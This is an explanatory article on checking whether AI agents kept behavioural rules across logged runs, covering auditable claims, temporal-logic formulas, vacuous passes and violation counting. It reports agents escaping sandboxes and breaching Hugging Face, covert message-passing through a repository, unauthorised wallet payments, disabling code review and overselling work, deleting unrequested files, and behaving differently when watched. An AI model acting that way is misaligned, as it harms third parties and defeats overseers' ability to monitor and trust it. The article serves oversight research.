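# Verifying that behavioural constraints hold across all logged runs of AI experiments

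## What does it mean for a rule to hold in every logged run?

Verifying a behavioural constraint across logged runs means checking, from stored records, whether an AI system broke a given rule in any of a set of experiments. The systems are mostly AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to run commands, open web pages, edit files or send messages, and that choose their own next step until they finish a task. Developers and outside evaluators set agents the same kinds of task thousands of times, and often report the outcome in a single sentence, such as "the agent never went online". That claim covers every run, though no person has watched most of them, and whether it is true can depend on how it is interpreted.

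A run is one execution of an AI system on one task, from start to finish. Some developers call it a session. The log is the stored record of a run, and a transcript is the log in readable form. A constraint is a rule about what the system must or must not do during a run. A violation is an event that the constraint forbids, or the absence of an event that it requires, such as an approval.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for one group of uses and from August 2028 for another. But it does not specify which records would settle a given claim, as Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

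### What a log contains

The log of an agent's run usually opens with the developer's instructions to the model and the text of the task. The model then writes a message, which may include a tool call (a request, in a fixed format, for the surrounding software to carry out some action). The software carries out the action and appends the result, and the model reads it and writes its next message. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or runs out of time. Some developers also keep the model's reasoning (its "chain of thought"), the text in which it works through a problem before it acts.

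Zhao and colleagues give an example of a log entry from an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The entry contains an identifier that links it to other systems' records of the same email, the agent's name and version number, the user for whom the agent acted, and the name of the tool, in this case one that sends email. It also contains the arguments of the call, which are the recipient and a hash of the attachment (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does). The remaining fields are a reference to the permission under which the agent sent the email and the time, to the second. The fields an entry needs depend on the rule, so without the recipient's address, this one could not be used to check whether the agent had followed a rule about recipients.

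Logs can take a long time to read. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and data, and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). At ten seconds per event, a person would need about 47 hours to read them all.

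### An experiment of 10,000 runs

Suppose a team of evaluators runs a coding agent 10,000 times in September 2026. In each run, the agent must fix a faulty program inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it from everything else. The agent may fetch software packages from one internal server and submit its work to another. The rule is that the agent contacts no network address outside an approved list, which contains only the addresses of those two servers. The team logs every run, and at the end of the month it announces that the rule held in every logged run.

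A reader could take that announcement in at least four ways:

- Nobody noticed a violation.
- The logs contain no violation.
- No violation occurred in any run.
- No violation will occur when the agent runs again.

"Nobody noticed a violation" describes what the readers of the logs noticed, so it can be true even when the logs contain a violation. It is true if the team opened fifty logs and saw nothing odd, and also if the team opened none. For example, if the log of run 6,412 contains a prohibited command that uploaded a file to a public hosting site, the statement can still be true because nobody has opened that log.

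"The logs contain no violation" is a claim about the records, and the team can make it after carefully reading all 10,000 logs. But the records cover only what the logging software captured. In run 212, the agent may have written a script that kept running in the background, and the software may have logged the command that started the script but none of the connections it opened. Every log could then be free of violations even though the agent reached an outside address. A run that crashed before its log was saved would not be among the 10,000, and finding no violations in the saved logs doesn't show whether any logs are missing.

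"No violation occurred in any run" is a claim about everything the agent did, recorded or not, and most people will understand the team's announcement this way. To infer this from clean logs, the team needs evidence that any forbidden connection would have left a trace somewhere.

"No violation will occur" is a prediction. Even a perfect record of past runs supports it only alongside an argument that future runs will resemble them. For example, the team may set tasks in October that need a package missing from the internal server, which would give an agent a reason to look elsewhere that it didn't have in September. If the team read only a sample of the logs, it also needs statistics to generalize from the sample.

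The statements get stronger down the list, at least if the records contain no invented events and the readers raise no false alarms. If no violation occurred, then the logs contain none, and if the logs contain none, nobody can have noticed one there. The reverse inferences don't hold. The weakest statement takes the least work to establish, and a team that has done only that work can easily write "the agent never did it" when it can only report that it noticed nothing.

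### Why one violation is enough

The claim that a rule held in every run is a universal claim. Number the runs from 1 to 10,000 and let V(r) be 1 if run r contains a violation and 0 if it does not. The team is claiming that

V(1) + V(2) + … + V(10,000) = 0.

A single run with V(r) = 1 makes the sum at least 1 and the claim false, whatever happened in the other 9,999 runs. Even after 9,999 clean runs, the claim can still be false, because the remaining run may contain a violation. Proving the claim therefore requires evidence about all 10,000 runs, but not necessarily reading each log by eye. If the sandbox has only one way out to the network, a complete record kept at that point covers every run.

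The one violation has to be genuine, and an alarm from an automated monitor is not proof of one. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a service that reviews agents' reasoning and actions, says that a flag indicates that the actions need review and does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. It also warns that the monitor can miss problems. For run 6,412, a reviewer would have to confirm that the agent issued the upload command (rather than, say, the evaluators' test script), that the connection took place, and that the address was not on the approved list.

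Zhao and colleagues turn this asymmetry into a short proof. They assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an action it took, but it never records an action it did not take. The records for September could therefore be exactly the same whether the agent kept the rule all month or broke it once and the breach went unrecorded. Anyone who judges from the records alone must give the same verdict in both cases. "The rule held" would be wrong if the agent broke it, and "the agent broke the rule" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only verdict that is never wrong is that the records do not show whether the rule held.

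An entry that establishes a forbidden connection is different, because under their assumption it could not exist if the rule had held. That assumption is reasonable where a developer keeps its own logs and would gain nothing by incriminating its own agent. Where somebody else could have planted or altered the entry, even showing that the rule was broken requires proof that the entry is authentic.

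### What makes a claim auditable

Since so much depends on which statement somebody is making, the claim itself needs fixing before anyone opens a log. Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy, and which version of it
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that the check requires, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
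- the decision rule, that is, which findings lead to which verdict

This definition is adapted from assurance engagements, in which a professional first checks whether the necessary evidence can be obtained, then tests an organisation's statement against agreed criteria. The claim "Our agent is safe" can't be audited because it names no policy, period, record or rule. The definition includes who writes the records because how far a record can be trusted depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. A team should choose its decision rule before reading the logs, because otherwise it can pick one that its logs happen to satisfy.

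An audit of a claim that every action in scope met a policy ends in one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the required records establish that an authenticated action in scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each of those actions met the policy. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

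The invented firm with the emailing agent gives an example of each. Its policy requires that a permission cover every external email with an attachment. A separate authorisation server issues these permissions, and a person must approve them before the email is sent. The firm claims that all such emails in March met the policy. For one email, the agent's log contains a click on "confirm" in the chat window and the mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the authorisation server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no permission covering the email. That one email contradicts the claim about March. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration. No surviving record contains a permission, but one may have existed, so the email is undecidable and reporting a violation would be a mistake. A missing permission establishes a violation only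 if the log that should contain it is complete. A third email matches in all the logs and met the policy, but to support the claim about March, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues invented this case as a teaching example. They have not tested their method by planting known violations in real records and checking whether auditors reach the right verdicts. The definition therefore rests on its logic, and how well auditors would apply it in practice is unknown.

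The same exercise works on a sentence that developers of agents like to use, "our agent never left its sandbox". For the experiment of 10,000 runs, an auditable version could look like this:

| Element | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim as stated | "Our agent never left its sandbox." |
| Policy and version | Network rule, version 1: the agent contacts no network address outside the approved list, version 1, which holds two addresses. |
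| Actions and period | Every outgoing connection that the agent, or any program it started, opened during the 10,000 logged runs of 1–30 September 2026. |
| Records and writers | The run logs, which the software around the agent writes. The firewall log from the sandbox's only network exit, which a separate infrastructure team keeps. |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if an authentic entry in either log establishes a connection from one of these runs to an address outside the list. Supported if the firewall log is complete for September, no connection could bypass the firewall, and every connection in the log went to an address on the list. Otherwise undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. |

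The new claim is narrower than the old one. Most people would say an agent had left its sandbox if it read another user's files on the same machine, but it could do that without opening a connection. Traffic to a permitted address can also be a problem. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in training had used an internal software repository as a message board, passing requests and answers between runs that should have been separate (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). If such a repository is on the approved list, runs can do this without breaking the network rule. Narrowing of this kind seems hard to avoid (the firm with the emailing agent also had to drop emails without attachments from its claim), but readers can at least find the gap by looking at the table, which they could not do from the original sentence.

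### OpenAI's review of its past runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face. The model that mainly drove the intrusion was an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. That one incident disproved any claim that OpenAI's agents never left their sandbox, but it did not show how many other cases there had been. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes how the company then looked for them by working backward month by month through its research and evaluation runs. The number of known cases grew as staff read the logs.

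On 16 September OpenAI published six cases, its first under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report of 25 September in the Jerusalem Post, cites a person briefed on the matter who said the company had found roughly two dozen by mid-September. Two people close to the company told Reuters that the number kept rising as teams searched internal logs and found cases they had not known about. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases by 16 October, four of them new that week.

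Most of those 19 cases dated from May or June. All four of the new ones happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it and made a payment from it to complete a task. The logged reasoning includes the model's doubts about whether it had permission. OpenAI discovered the case in September, when somebody looked, so the logs had contained an unnoticed violation for more than two months. Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported finding comparable behaviour after the Hugging Face incident prompted them to search, according to The Jerusalem Post.

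More reading of the logs does not explain the whole rise from six to 19, because at least one of the 19 cases was a new event, from 6 October. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) notes that the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides whether to publish a case. In mid-October the page listed fewer cases than insiders had counted a month earlier. Researchers and journalists had also exposed one case before OpenAI did, in which agents took over a German wiki page as a message board.

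Other figures from the same weeks count images, organisations or incidents, so they can't be added into one total, and without the number of runs they don't give a rate of misbehaviour. On 25 September OpenAI reported 53 instances in which agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to hosting sites, and it had by then notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026). By 1 October it had informed more than 100 organisations, according to Reuters, via Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

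OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company's page on the review, calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind "that we have identified from our models to date". This covers only what the company had noticed, so something worse could have happened in a month the review had not yet reached. Such a month is not undecidable in Zhao and colleagues' sense, because reading its records may settle the question.

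## How must a rule be written so that a log can settle it?

A log is a sequence of events, so checking a rule against it requires turning the rule's wording into a test that takes a sequence of events and returns a verdict. For the rule "the agent contacts no network address outside an approved list", the test's author first picks facts that a reader can look up for each event separately, then states which sequences of those facts are allowed.

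The rule needs only two facts about each event. Let c be true if the agent, or a program it started, opened a network connection, and let a be true if it opened a connection to an address on the approved list. These definitions settle questions that the English sentence leaves open. For example, if the firewall blocks an attempt, c is false because no connection opened. A team that counted blocked attempts as connections could report a different number of violations from the same logs.

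### From a sentence to a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is a notation for statements about the order of events. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, build its formulas from basic facts such as c and a, the words "not" (¬) and "or" (∨), and two operators for time:

- X φ ("next") is true at an event if φ is true at the event after it.
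- φ U ψ ("until") is true at an event if ψ is true at that event or a later one, and φ is true at every event before then.

Two abbreviations do most of the work in practice. F φ ("finally") stands for true U φ and means that φ is true now or at some later event. G φ ("globally") stands for ¬F¬φ and means that φ is true now and at every later event. The network rule then becomes

G(c → a),

where c → a is short for ¬c ∨ a. It is true of every event that is not a connection, and of every connection to an approved address.

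Suppose that the log of run 6,412, cut down to five events, looks like this:

| Event | What the agent did | c | a | c → a | Verdict if the run is still going |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Opened the faulty program | no | no | true | inconclusive |
| 2 | Fetched a package from the internal package server | yes | yes | true | inconclusive |
| 3 | Ran the program's tests | no | no | true | inconclusive |
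| 4 | Uploaded a file to a public hosting site | yes | no | false | false |
| 5 | Submitted its work to the other internal server | yes | yes | true | false |

To evaluate G(c → a) at event 1, we rewrite it as ¬F(c ∧ ¬a) and look for an event where c is true and a is false. Events 1 and 3 are not connections, and event 2 is a connection to an approved address. Event 4 is a connection to an unapproved address, so F(c ∧ ¬a) is true and the rule is false for this run, even though event 5 is harmless.

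Other rules concern order. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, surveys several languages for writing agents' rules in a form that software can check, among them Agent-C, whose typical rule is "authenticate before accessing records". It is tempting to write this as ¬access U authenticate. But "until" requires the agent to authenticate at some point, so an agent that finishes its run without authenticating or opening any record would break the rule, which is surely not what the author meant. The formula needs an exception for that case:

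(¬access U authenticate) ∨ G ¬access.

Mistakes like this are easy to make and hard to see in the results, because software applies a wrong formula to 10,000 logs the same way it applies a right one.

### Rules that a finite log can refute

A finite piece of log is enough to refute the network rule. Event 4 of run 6,412 broke the rule, and nothing the agent does later in that run can undo the violation. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, who gave the standard definitions in 1985, call such a rule a safety property, meaning that any sequence of events that breaks it has a finite beginning that already proves the violation.

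A liveness property is a rule that no finite beginning of a run can violate, because the agent could still do what the rule requires later. An example is "The agent eventually deletes its temporary password." If the agent hasn't deleted it after 500 events, it could still do so at event 501.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule about single sequences is a safety property and a liveness property joined by "and". Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) give another proof, checked by computer, in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. For example, the tempting version of the authentication rule, ¬access U authenticate, is equivalent to the corrected version (a safety property) together with F authenticate (a liveness property). Someone watching a running agent could catch it opening a record before authenticating, but could not establish that it will never authenticate.

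Software that watches a running system therefore needs a way to express that the matter is still open. Bauer and colleagues use three truth values. Let u be the events so far. The verdict on a rule φ is

- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- inconclusive, otherwise.

This explains the last column of the table. The network rule becomes false at event 4, but it can never become true while the run continues, since the agent could always connect to an outside address next. A monitor that checks this rule live can therefore only raise an alarm or remain inconclusive. By contrast, a single event at which φ is true makes F φ permanently true, and no finite number of events can make it false.

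No finite log can settle some rules, such as "every request is eventually acknowledged", written G(r → F k), where r is a request and k an acknowledgement. Whatever the log contains, the rule fails if only requests follow and holds if only acknowledgements follow. Amjad and colleagues conclude that no run-time monitor will be useful for this rule. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, find that unsatisfying because such rules are common in practice, so they split "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The verdict is presumably false while a request is outstanding and presumably true once the acknowledgement arrives. This is more informative, though the next event can overturn either verdict.

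### When a run has ended

Infinite continuations suit a server meant to run indefinitely, but an agent's run ends, and most checks of logged runs happen afterwards. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* defines the same operators for sequences with a last event. G φ then means that φ is true at every event through the last one, and F φ means that φ is true at one or more of those events. Because no later event can change the result, every formula is either true or false. Kallwies et al. likewise consider two truth values adequate for completed executions.

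So a complete log can confirm that the agent followed the network rule, which a live monitor could never do. The log can also show that the agent broke the password rule, if the run ended before the agent deleted the password.

All of this depends on knowing that the log ends where the run ended. If the background script in run 212 keeps running after the agent's final answer, the last logged event is not the last thing that happened. If the logging software crashed halfway through a run, the log covers only the first part, and an auditor who finds no violation in it can't conclude that the agent kept the network rule. The missing events will never arrive, so the run stays undecidable unless another record covers them. It helps if the software writes an explicit end marker after the last process has stopped.

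A few formulas change their meaning when the sequence is finite. Suppose a developer wants an agent to keep reporting to its supervisor and writes G F report, "at every point, there is a report now or later". This requires infinitely many reports on an infinite sequence, but on a finite one it only requires the last event to be a report, as De Giacomo and Vardi show. An agent that first reported at event 901, the last of its run, would comply. The developer can avoid this by requiring a specific frequency, such as at least one report in any 20 consecutive events. This rule is also a safety property, since 20 events without a report refute it whether or not the run has ended. Adding a deadline to the password rule makes it a safety property too.

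### Rules that a run never tested

A run in which the agent opens no connections satisfies G(c → a), because c is false at every event and c → a is therefore true. The run satisfies the rule vacuously, meaning that the situation the rule governs never arose. This problem has long been familiar in hardware verification. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* explains that a system can satisfy "every request is eventually followed by a grant" because it never sends a request. Researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. According to the passage quoted in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), those passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment.

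The remedy is to split the rule into the condition under which it applies and the behaviour it then requires, and to treat runs that never meet the condition as a separate outcome. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) does this for records of business processes. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes a "violation ratio", which is the number of times a rule was broken divided by the number of times it applied, or 0 if it never applied. An untested rule therefore has the same violation ratio as one that an agent kept a thousand times. The companion "fulfilment ratio" distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 for the untested rule and 100% for the one the agent kept. Reporting the number of times the rule applied would also distinguish them.

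Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, apply the idea to skills, which are files of reusable instructions that an AI agent consults while it works. They used a language model and human auditors to rewrite the instructions in 202 skills as 4,283 constraints of the form "When (condition), the agent shall (behaviour)". For example, when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it shall use Excel formulas to calculate them. A run covers this constraint only if the agent adds calculated values; loading the skill or talking about the instruction isn't enough. The agent passes if it uses formulas and fails if it calculates the values in Python and pastes them in.

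They ran five combinations of agent software and model three times each on 87 tasks. The runs covered an average of 38.66% to 45.51% of the constraints, depending on the combination, so on average more than half went untested. Even when the agent solved its task, average coverage was only 50.21–61.29%. Among covered constraints, the pass rate was 73.3% in successful runs and 69.5% in unsuccessful ones. With about 43% coverage and a 70% pass rate, failures are 13% of all pairs of constraint and run, so someone who counted untested constraints as obeyed would report 87% compliance instead of 70%.

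These figures come from a language model that labelled the runs. In a sample of 359 cases, it agreed with human labels 88.58% of the time on whether a run covered the constraint, which leaves room for error but not enough to explain the gap. It is more of a problem that Tan and colleagues count an omission as a failure. If the agent adds values and the log contains no sign of a formula, the verdict is "fail". As with the missing email permission, this is fair only if the log is complete.

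A run is a better test of the network rule when the agent needs a package and the internal server does not deliver it. Checking only whether c is true does not single out these runs, because the agent connects to fetch packages and submit its work in all 10,000 September runs, which makes c true somewhere in every log. When the server works, fetching a package gives the agent no reason to connect anywhere else.

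Suppose all 10,000 logs are clean, but the internal server was down for part of one afternoon, so 40 runs could not get a package they needed. The team can truthfully report no violations in 10,000 runs, but only those 40 are evidence of how the agent behaves when it can't get a package. Suppose the agent uses an outside address in 5% of runs that hit an outage and in no others. If the runs are independent, the probability of no violations in 40 such runs is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If all 10,000 runs had hit an outage, the same agent would have broken the rule about 500 times.

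The other 9,960 runs are good evidence that the agent does not go outside when everything works. They also count in full towards the claim that no violation occurred in September, since an agent that keeps a rule vacuously has still kept it. But they give little support to the prediction that the agent will keep the rule during the next outage.

The condition should be something the environment causes, like the outage, rather than something the agent decides. If the team counted only runs in which the agent had searched for an outside server, it would leave out agents that never consider one, and would be measuring how often agents that search for a server go on to use it.

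### When the log format lacks a field

The team can pick out the 40 runs only if the logs record whether each fetch succeeded. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states the general point as a proposition about structural policies, its term for rules that a program can check from recorded fields, such as "tool X requires prior user approval".

Suppose a run has at least one step whose record could help to decide a rule. If all such records lack the same required field, the rule cannot be decided from the run's log.

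The proof follows from their definition, which says that deciding the rule requires every field in F and that each field may come from any step in S. If no step supplies one of the fields, the pooled records of all the steps lack it too, so the rule cannot be decided.

Nian and colleagues do not consider this deep, but its practical consequence is large, because a log format applies to every run. Suppose the logging software records the name of each tool call, its time and whether it succeeded:

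| Rule | Fields required | Decidable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 200 tool calls in a run | tool name | yes |
| No connection to an address outside the approved list | tool name, destination | no |
| No upload to a public hosting site | tool name, destination | no |
| No package installed without approval | tool name, approval | no |

Only one rule in four is decidable from this log format, and ten million more runs logged the same way would not change that. If the format also recorded the destination, three in four would be decidable. Nian and colleagues propose this share of decidable rules as a measure of how checkable a system is. A team can estimate it before the first run by comparing its rules with its log format. After the runs, it may be too late to fill in a missing field, because the data can't be recovered unless another record captured it. In the experiment, the firewall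 log might still hold the destinations.

The definition is too strict for rules with several parts, such as "every email has an approval and goes to an address inside the firm". If the log has no approval field but shows an email to an outside address, the agent has plainly broken the rule, yet the rule counts as undecidable because a required field is missing. Splitting the rule into one about approvals and one about addresses solves this. Tan and colleagues split compound instructions in the same way, so that each constraint has one condition and one required behaviour.

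### Rules about meaning

Other rules remain hard to check even when the log is complete. One example from Nian and colleagues is that an agent "should not disclose information that could identify the customer". The log may hold the full text of every message the agent sent, but no field records whether a message could identify the customer. A message that mentions "the only dentist in the village" contains no name, address or account number, but it may still identify the customer, depending on what the recipient knows.

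One way around this is to replace the rule with a narrower one about recorded fields, such as "no outgoing message contains a name, address or account number from the customer database". A program can check this on every log and get the same answer each time. It will miss people who are identified in other ways, such as the dentist, and it will flag a harmless message to a supplier who shares a customer's surname. A team that adopts this rule should report only that the agent sent no listed identifiers, not that it disclosed nothing identifying.

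The alternative is to keep the meaning and have a person or a language model judge each message. If d stands for "this message discloses identifying information", the temporal part of the rule is G ¬d. All of the difficulty is in deciding whether d is true of each message, and any errors there carry over into the verdict. The labels in Tan and colleagues' study give an idea of how common these errors are. With written criteria and a choice of "not covered", "pass" and "fail", two people agreed in 95.54% of 359 cases, and the language model agreed with the human labels in 81.89%. Tan and colleagues chose those constraints because an observer could check them from a run, so I expect worse agreement on what identifies a person.

 

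Nian and colleagues leave open which rules about meaning a program could ever decide from records, and how much more those records would need to contain.

### Rules about sets of runs

Every rule so far applies to one run at a time. In Bauer and colleagues' account of runtime verification, a correctness property likewise specifies which individual executions are admissible. But some of the things people most want to know about an agent cannot be judged from a single run, such as whether being told that it is watched changes its behaviour.

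Suppose the evaluators give an agent the same task twice, and the package server is down both times. In one run they tell the agent that a person is watching, and it stops and reports the failure. In the other they tell it nothing, and it submits unfinished work without comment. It contacts no outside address in either run. The violation is the difference in behaviour between the two runs, so a checker has to compare both logs to find it.

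A reader who checks runs one at a time, however good, cannot catch an agent that reports the failure only when it is watched. An agent that always reports the failure keeps the rule, so the reader must pass a run in which a watched agent reports it. An agent that never reports it also keeps the rule, whatever else is wrong with it, so the reader must pass a run in which an unwatched agent stays silent. An agent that reports only when watched produces exactly these two kinds of run, so the reader passes all of them.

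Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such rules hyperproperties in 2008. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if each of its runs belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its runs is one of them. They were interested in computer security, where a typical policy is that what ordinary users see must not depend on secret data. The rule about being watched has the same structure, with the notice to the agent in place of the secret data.

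Rates are hyperproperties too. Bhardwaj's contracts for agents require, among other things, that the constraints hold with at least a stated probability, and no single session can show whether they do. An agent can satisfy such a contract and still break a constraint in some sessions, so satisfying it is weaker than following the rule in every run.

Two runs are enough to refute the rule about being watched if a program always responds to the same input in the same way. Agents built on language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even with identical instructions, and almost any agent would fail a rule that demanded identical actions. A workable rule compares rates, such as the share of outages that the agent reports with and without the notice. Checking it requires many runs of each kind and a log field that records which runs included the notice. In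 September the evaluators gave every run the same instructions on this point, so the 10,000 logs can't be used for this comparison.

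## How much does the count depend on what is called a violation?

Two people can read the same complete log and count different numbers of violations, because they disagree about which events to count. Suppose the internal package server is down during run 3,077 of the September experiment. The firewall blocks known package sites but not every outside address, and the log looks like this:

| Event | What happened |
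| --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent requested a package from the internal package server and got no answer. |
| 2 | It requested the package from a public package site, and the firewall blocked the connection. |
| 3 | It tried the same site again, and the firewall blocked it again. |
| 4 | It told the submission server, which is on the approved list, to download the package from the public site and pass it on. The server did. |
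| 5 | It opened a documentation page on a public website. |
| 6 | It opened a second page there, over a new connection. |
| 7 | The run crashed before the agent submitted its work. |

Whether the agent broke the network rule, and how often, depends on the definition:

| What counts as a violation | Events counted | Count | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A completed connection to an address outside the list | 5, 6 | 2 | broken |
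| The same, plus blocked attempts | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | broken |
| A completed connection, plus reaching an outside address through an approved server | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | broken |
| Only a completed connection that uploaded a file or brought in software | none | 0 | kept |
| The same, plus doing either through an approved server | 4 | 1 | broken |
| A run with at least one completed connection | 5 and 6 together | 1 | broken |
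| A completed connection in a run that finished | run excluded | none | no verdict |

If the agent had stopped after event 3, the verdict would be "kept" under the first definition and "broken" under the second. Event 4 is arguably the worst thing the agent did, since it brought outside software into the sandbox, but the rule as written doesn't cover it.

### Blocked attempts

The team can use completed connections to see what the agent did to the outside world, and attempts to see what it tries to do when it gets stuck. If the firewall blocked every outside address, no agent could complete a connection, however badly it behaved, and a count of zero would be evidence only that the firewall works.

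Researchers differ on whether a violating action must be carried out to count. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only violating actions that the agent executed, excluding those that were only proposed or were blocked. *DoppelVet* (2026), which includes tests of agents in simulated retail customer service, records a forbidden tool call even if the call fails.

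The count can change a lot depending on whether it includes attempted violations or only successful ones. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in one group of scenarios, the model Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and succeeded in 41%. The two rates come from different test environments, though, so the choice of what to count may not explain the whole gap.

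### Limits that nobody wrote down

An agent can do damage without breaking any written rule. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy a folder of five files, one of which is a backup with the only copy of a production system's credentials. The user doesn't mention the backup, and three of the four agent products tested deleted it.

They call an action overeager if it lies outside what the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and either changes something or reads from a location on a list of sensitive ones. An intention that the agent never acts on doesn't count. Their benchmark has 500 scenarios, and they did about 7,500 runs on the four products with six underlying models. They listed the out-of-bounds actions for each scenario in advance, and a program checked the records for them. The share of overeager runs ranged from 0.2%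 to 27.7%, depending on the product and model.

In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in a block of text stating what the user had consented to. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 was overeager in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% without it. The program applied the same checks to both versions, so the agent behaved differently. But a reader who counted only breaches of stated consent would have reported no violations in either version, because the version without the block had no stated consent to breach. The 17.1% comes from a small, hand-picked set. When the researchers also varied four other features of the scenarios at random, removing the block raised the rate by only 2.6 percentage points.

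Counting violations of implied limits requires deciding what the user implied. Qu and colleagues could do this because they designed the scenarios, but someone reading logs of real work has to guess.

Written rules also leave room for interpretation. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) checked 353 tool calls in which an airline's simulated customer-service agent changed data. Under a strict reading of the airline's policy, 66.3% of the calls broke it. That fell to 36.8%, or about 104 fewer calls, under a more permissive reading of a single clause about when the agent needs the customer's confirmation.

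### Any breach or only a severe one

The research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 sessions from its own work and a public dataset called SWE-chat to measure how often coding agents misbehave in real use (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). The team looked for two behaviours: "overselling", which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and "monitor evasion", which means weakening a review or check without the user's permission.

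A language model applied a written rubric to each session and decided whether the behaviour was present and, if so, whether it was severe. A case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. A second model then made the best case against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives these rates:

| Sessions | Behaviour | Any case | Severe case |
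| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |

On SWE-chat, counting only severe cases reduces the rate of monitor evasion by a factor of almost eight and the rate of overselling by a factor of 19. Overselling is more than twice as common as monitor evasion when all cases are counted, but no more common when only severe cases are.

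The rubric's examples show where the threshold for severity lies. In one session classed as severe, an agent switched off the required review on a project's main branch, merged its own unreviewed changes and switched the review back on. In another, an agent skipped the automatic checks when it saved its work, but a person still had to approve the work before it went any further. This was classed as monitor evasion, but not as severe.

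Under the rubric, the model must also treat a case as not severe if the transcript doesn't show whether it is. This avoids false accusations, but missing information then lowers the severe rate. Zhao and colleagues would call such a case undecidable.

Raising the severity threshold for a violation can also reduce a large count to zero. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' trajectories over five months, and none of the real conversations triggered the highest severity level, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system.

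Bhardwaj sorts rules, rather than breaches, by severity. An agent must never break a hard constraint, such as the ban on leaking personal data. It may break a soft constraint, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers within a set number of steps. Under Transluce's rubrics, a later repair does not cancel a breach, so an agent that disables a check and restores it two steps later has committed monitor evasion. The same agent would have complied with a soft constraint that allowed three steps for recovery.

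Bhardwaj tested these contracts in 1,980 sessions. In the main experiment, seven models acted as financial advisers, each in 30 sessions with a contract enforced and 30 without. Depending on the model, the software detected an average of 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session with the contract and 0 to 0.3 without it. Bhardwaj concludes that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go undetected. I don't think the data support this, because the same software evaluated the logs of the sessions without a contract afterwards and should have found any violations in them. Either the agents broke more soft constraints when they had a contract, or the software treated live sessions and stored logs differently.

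### Counting actions, runs or rules

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) present AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check the agent's logs against them. They applied it to 424 logs of simulated customer service. One rule forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule 449 times across 128 of its 140 runs, which makes 449 violations if each action counts, 128 if each run with a violation counts once, and one if each broken rule counts once.

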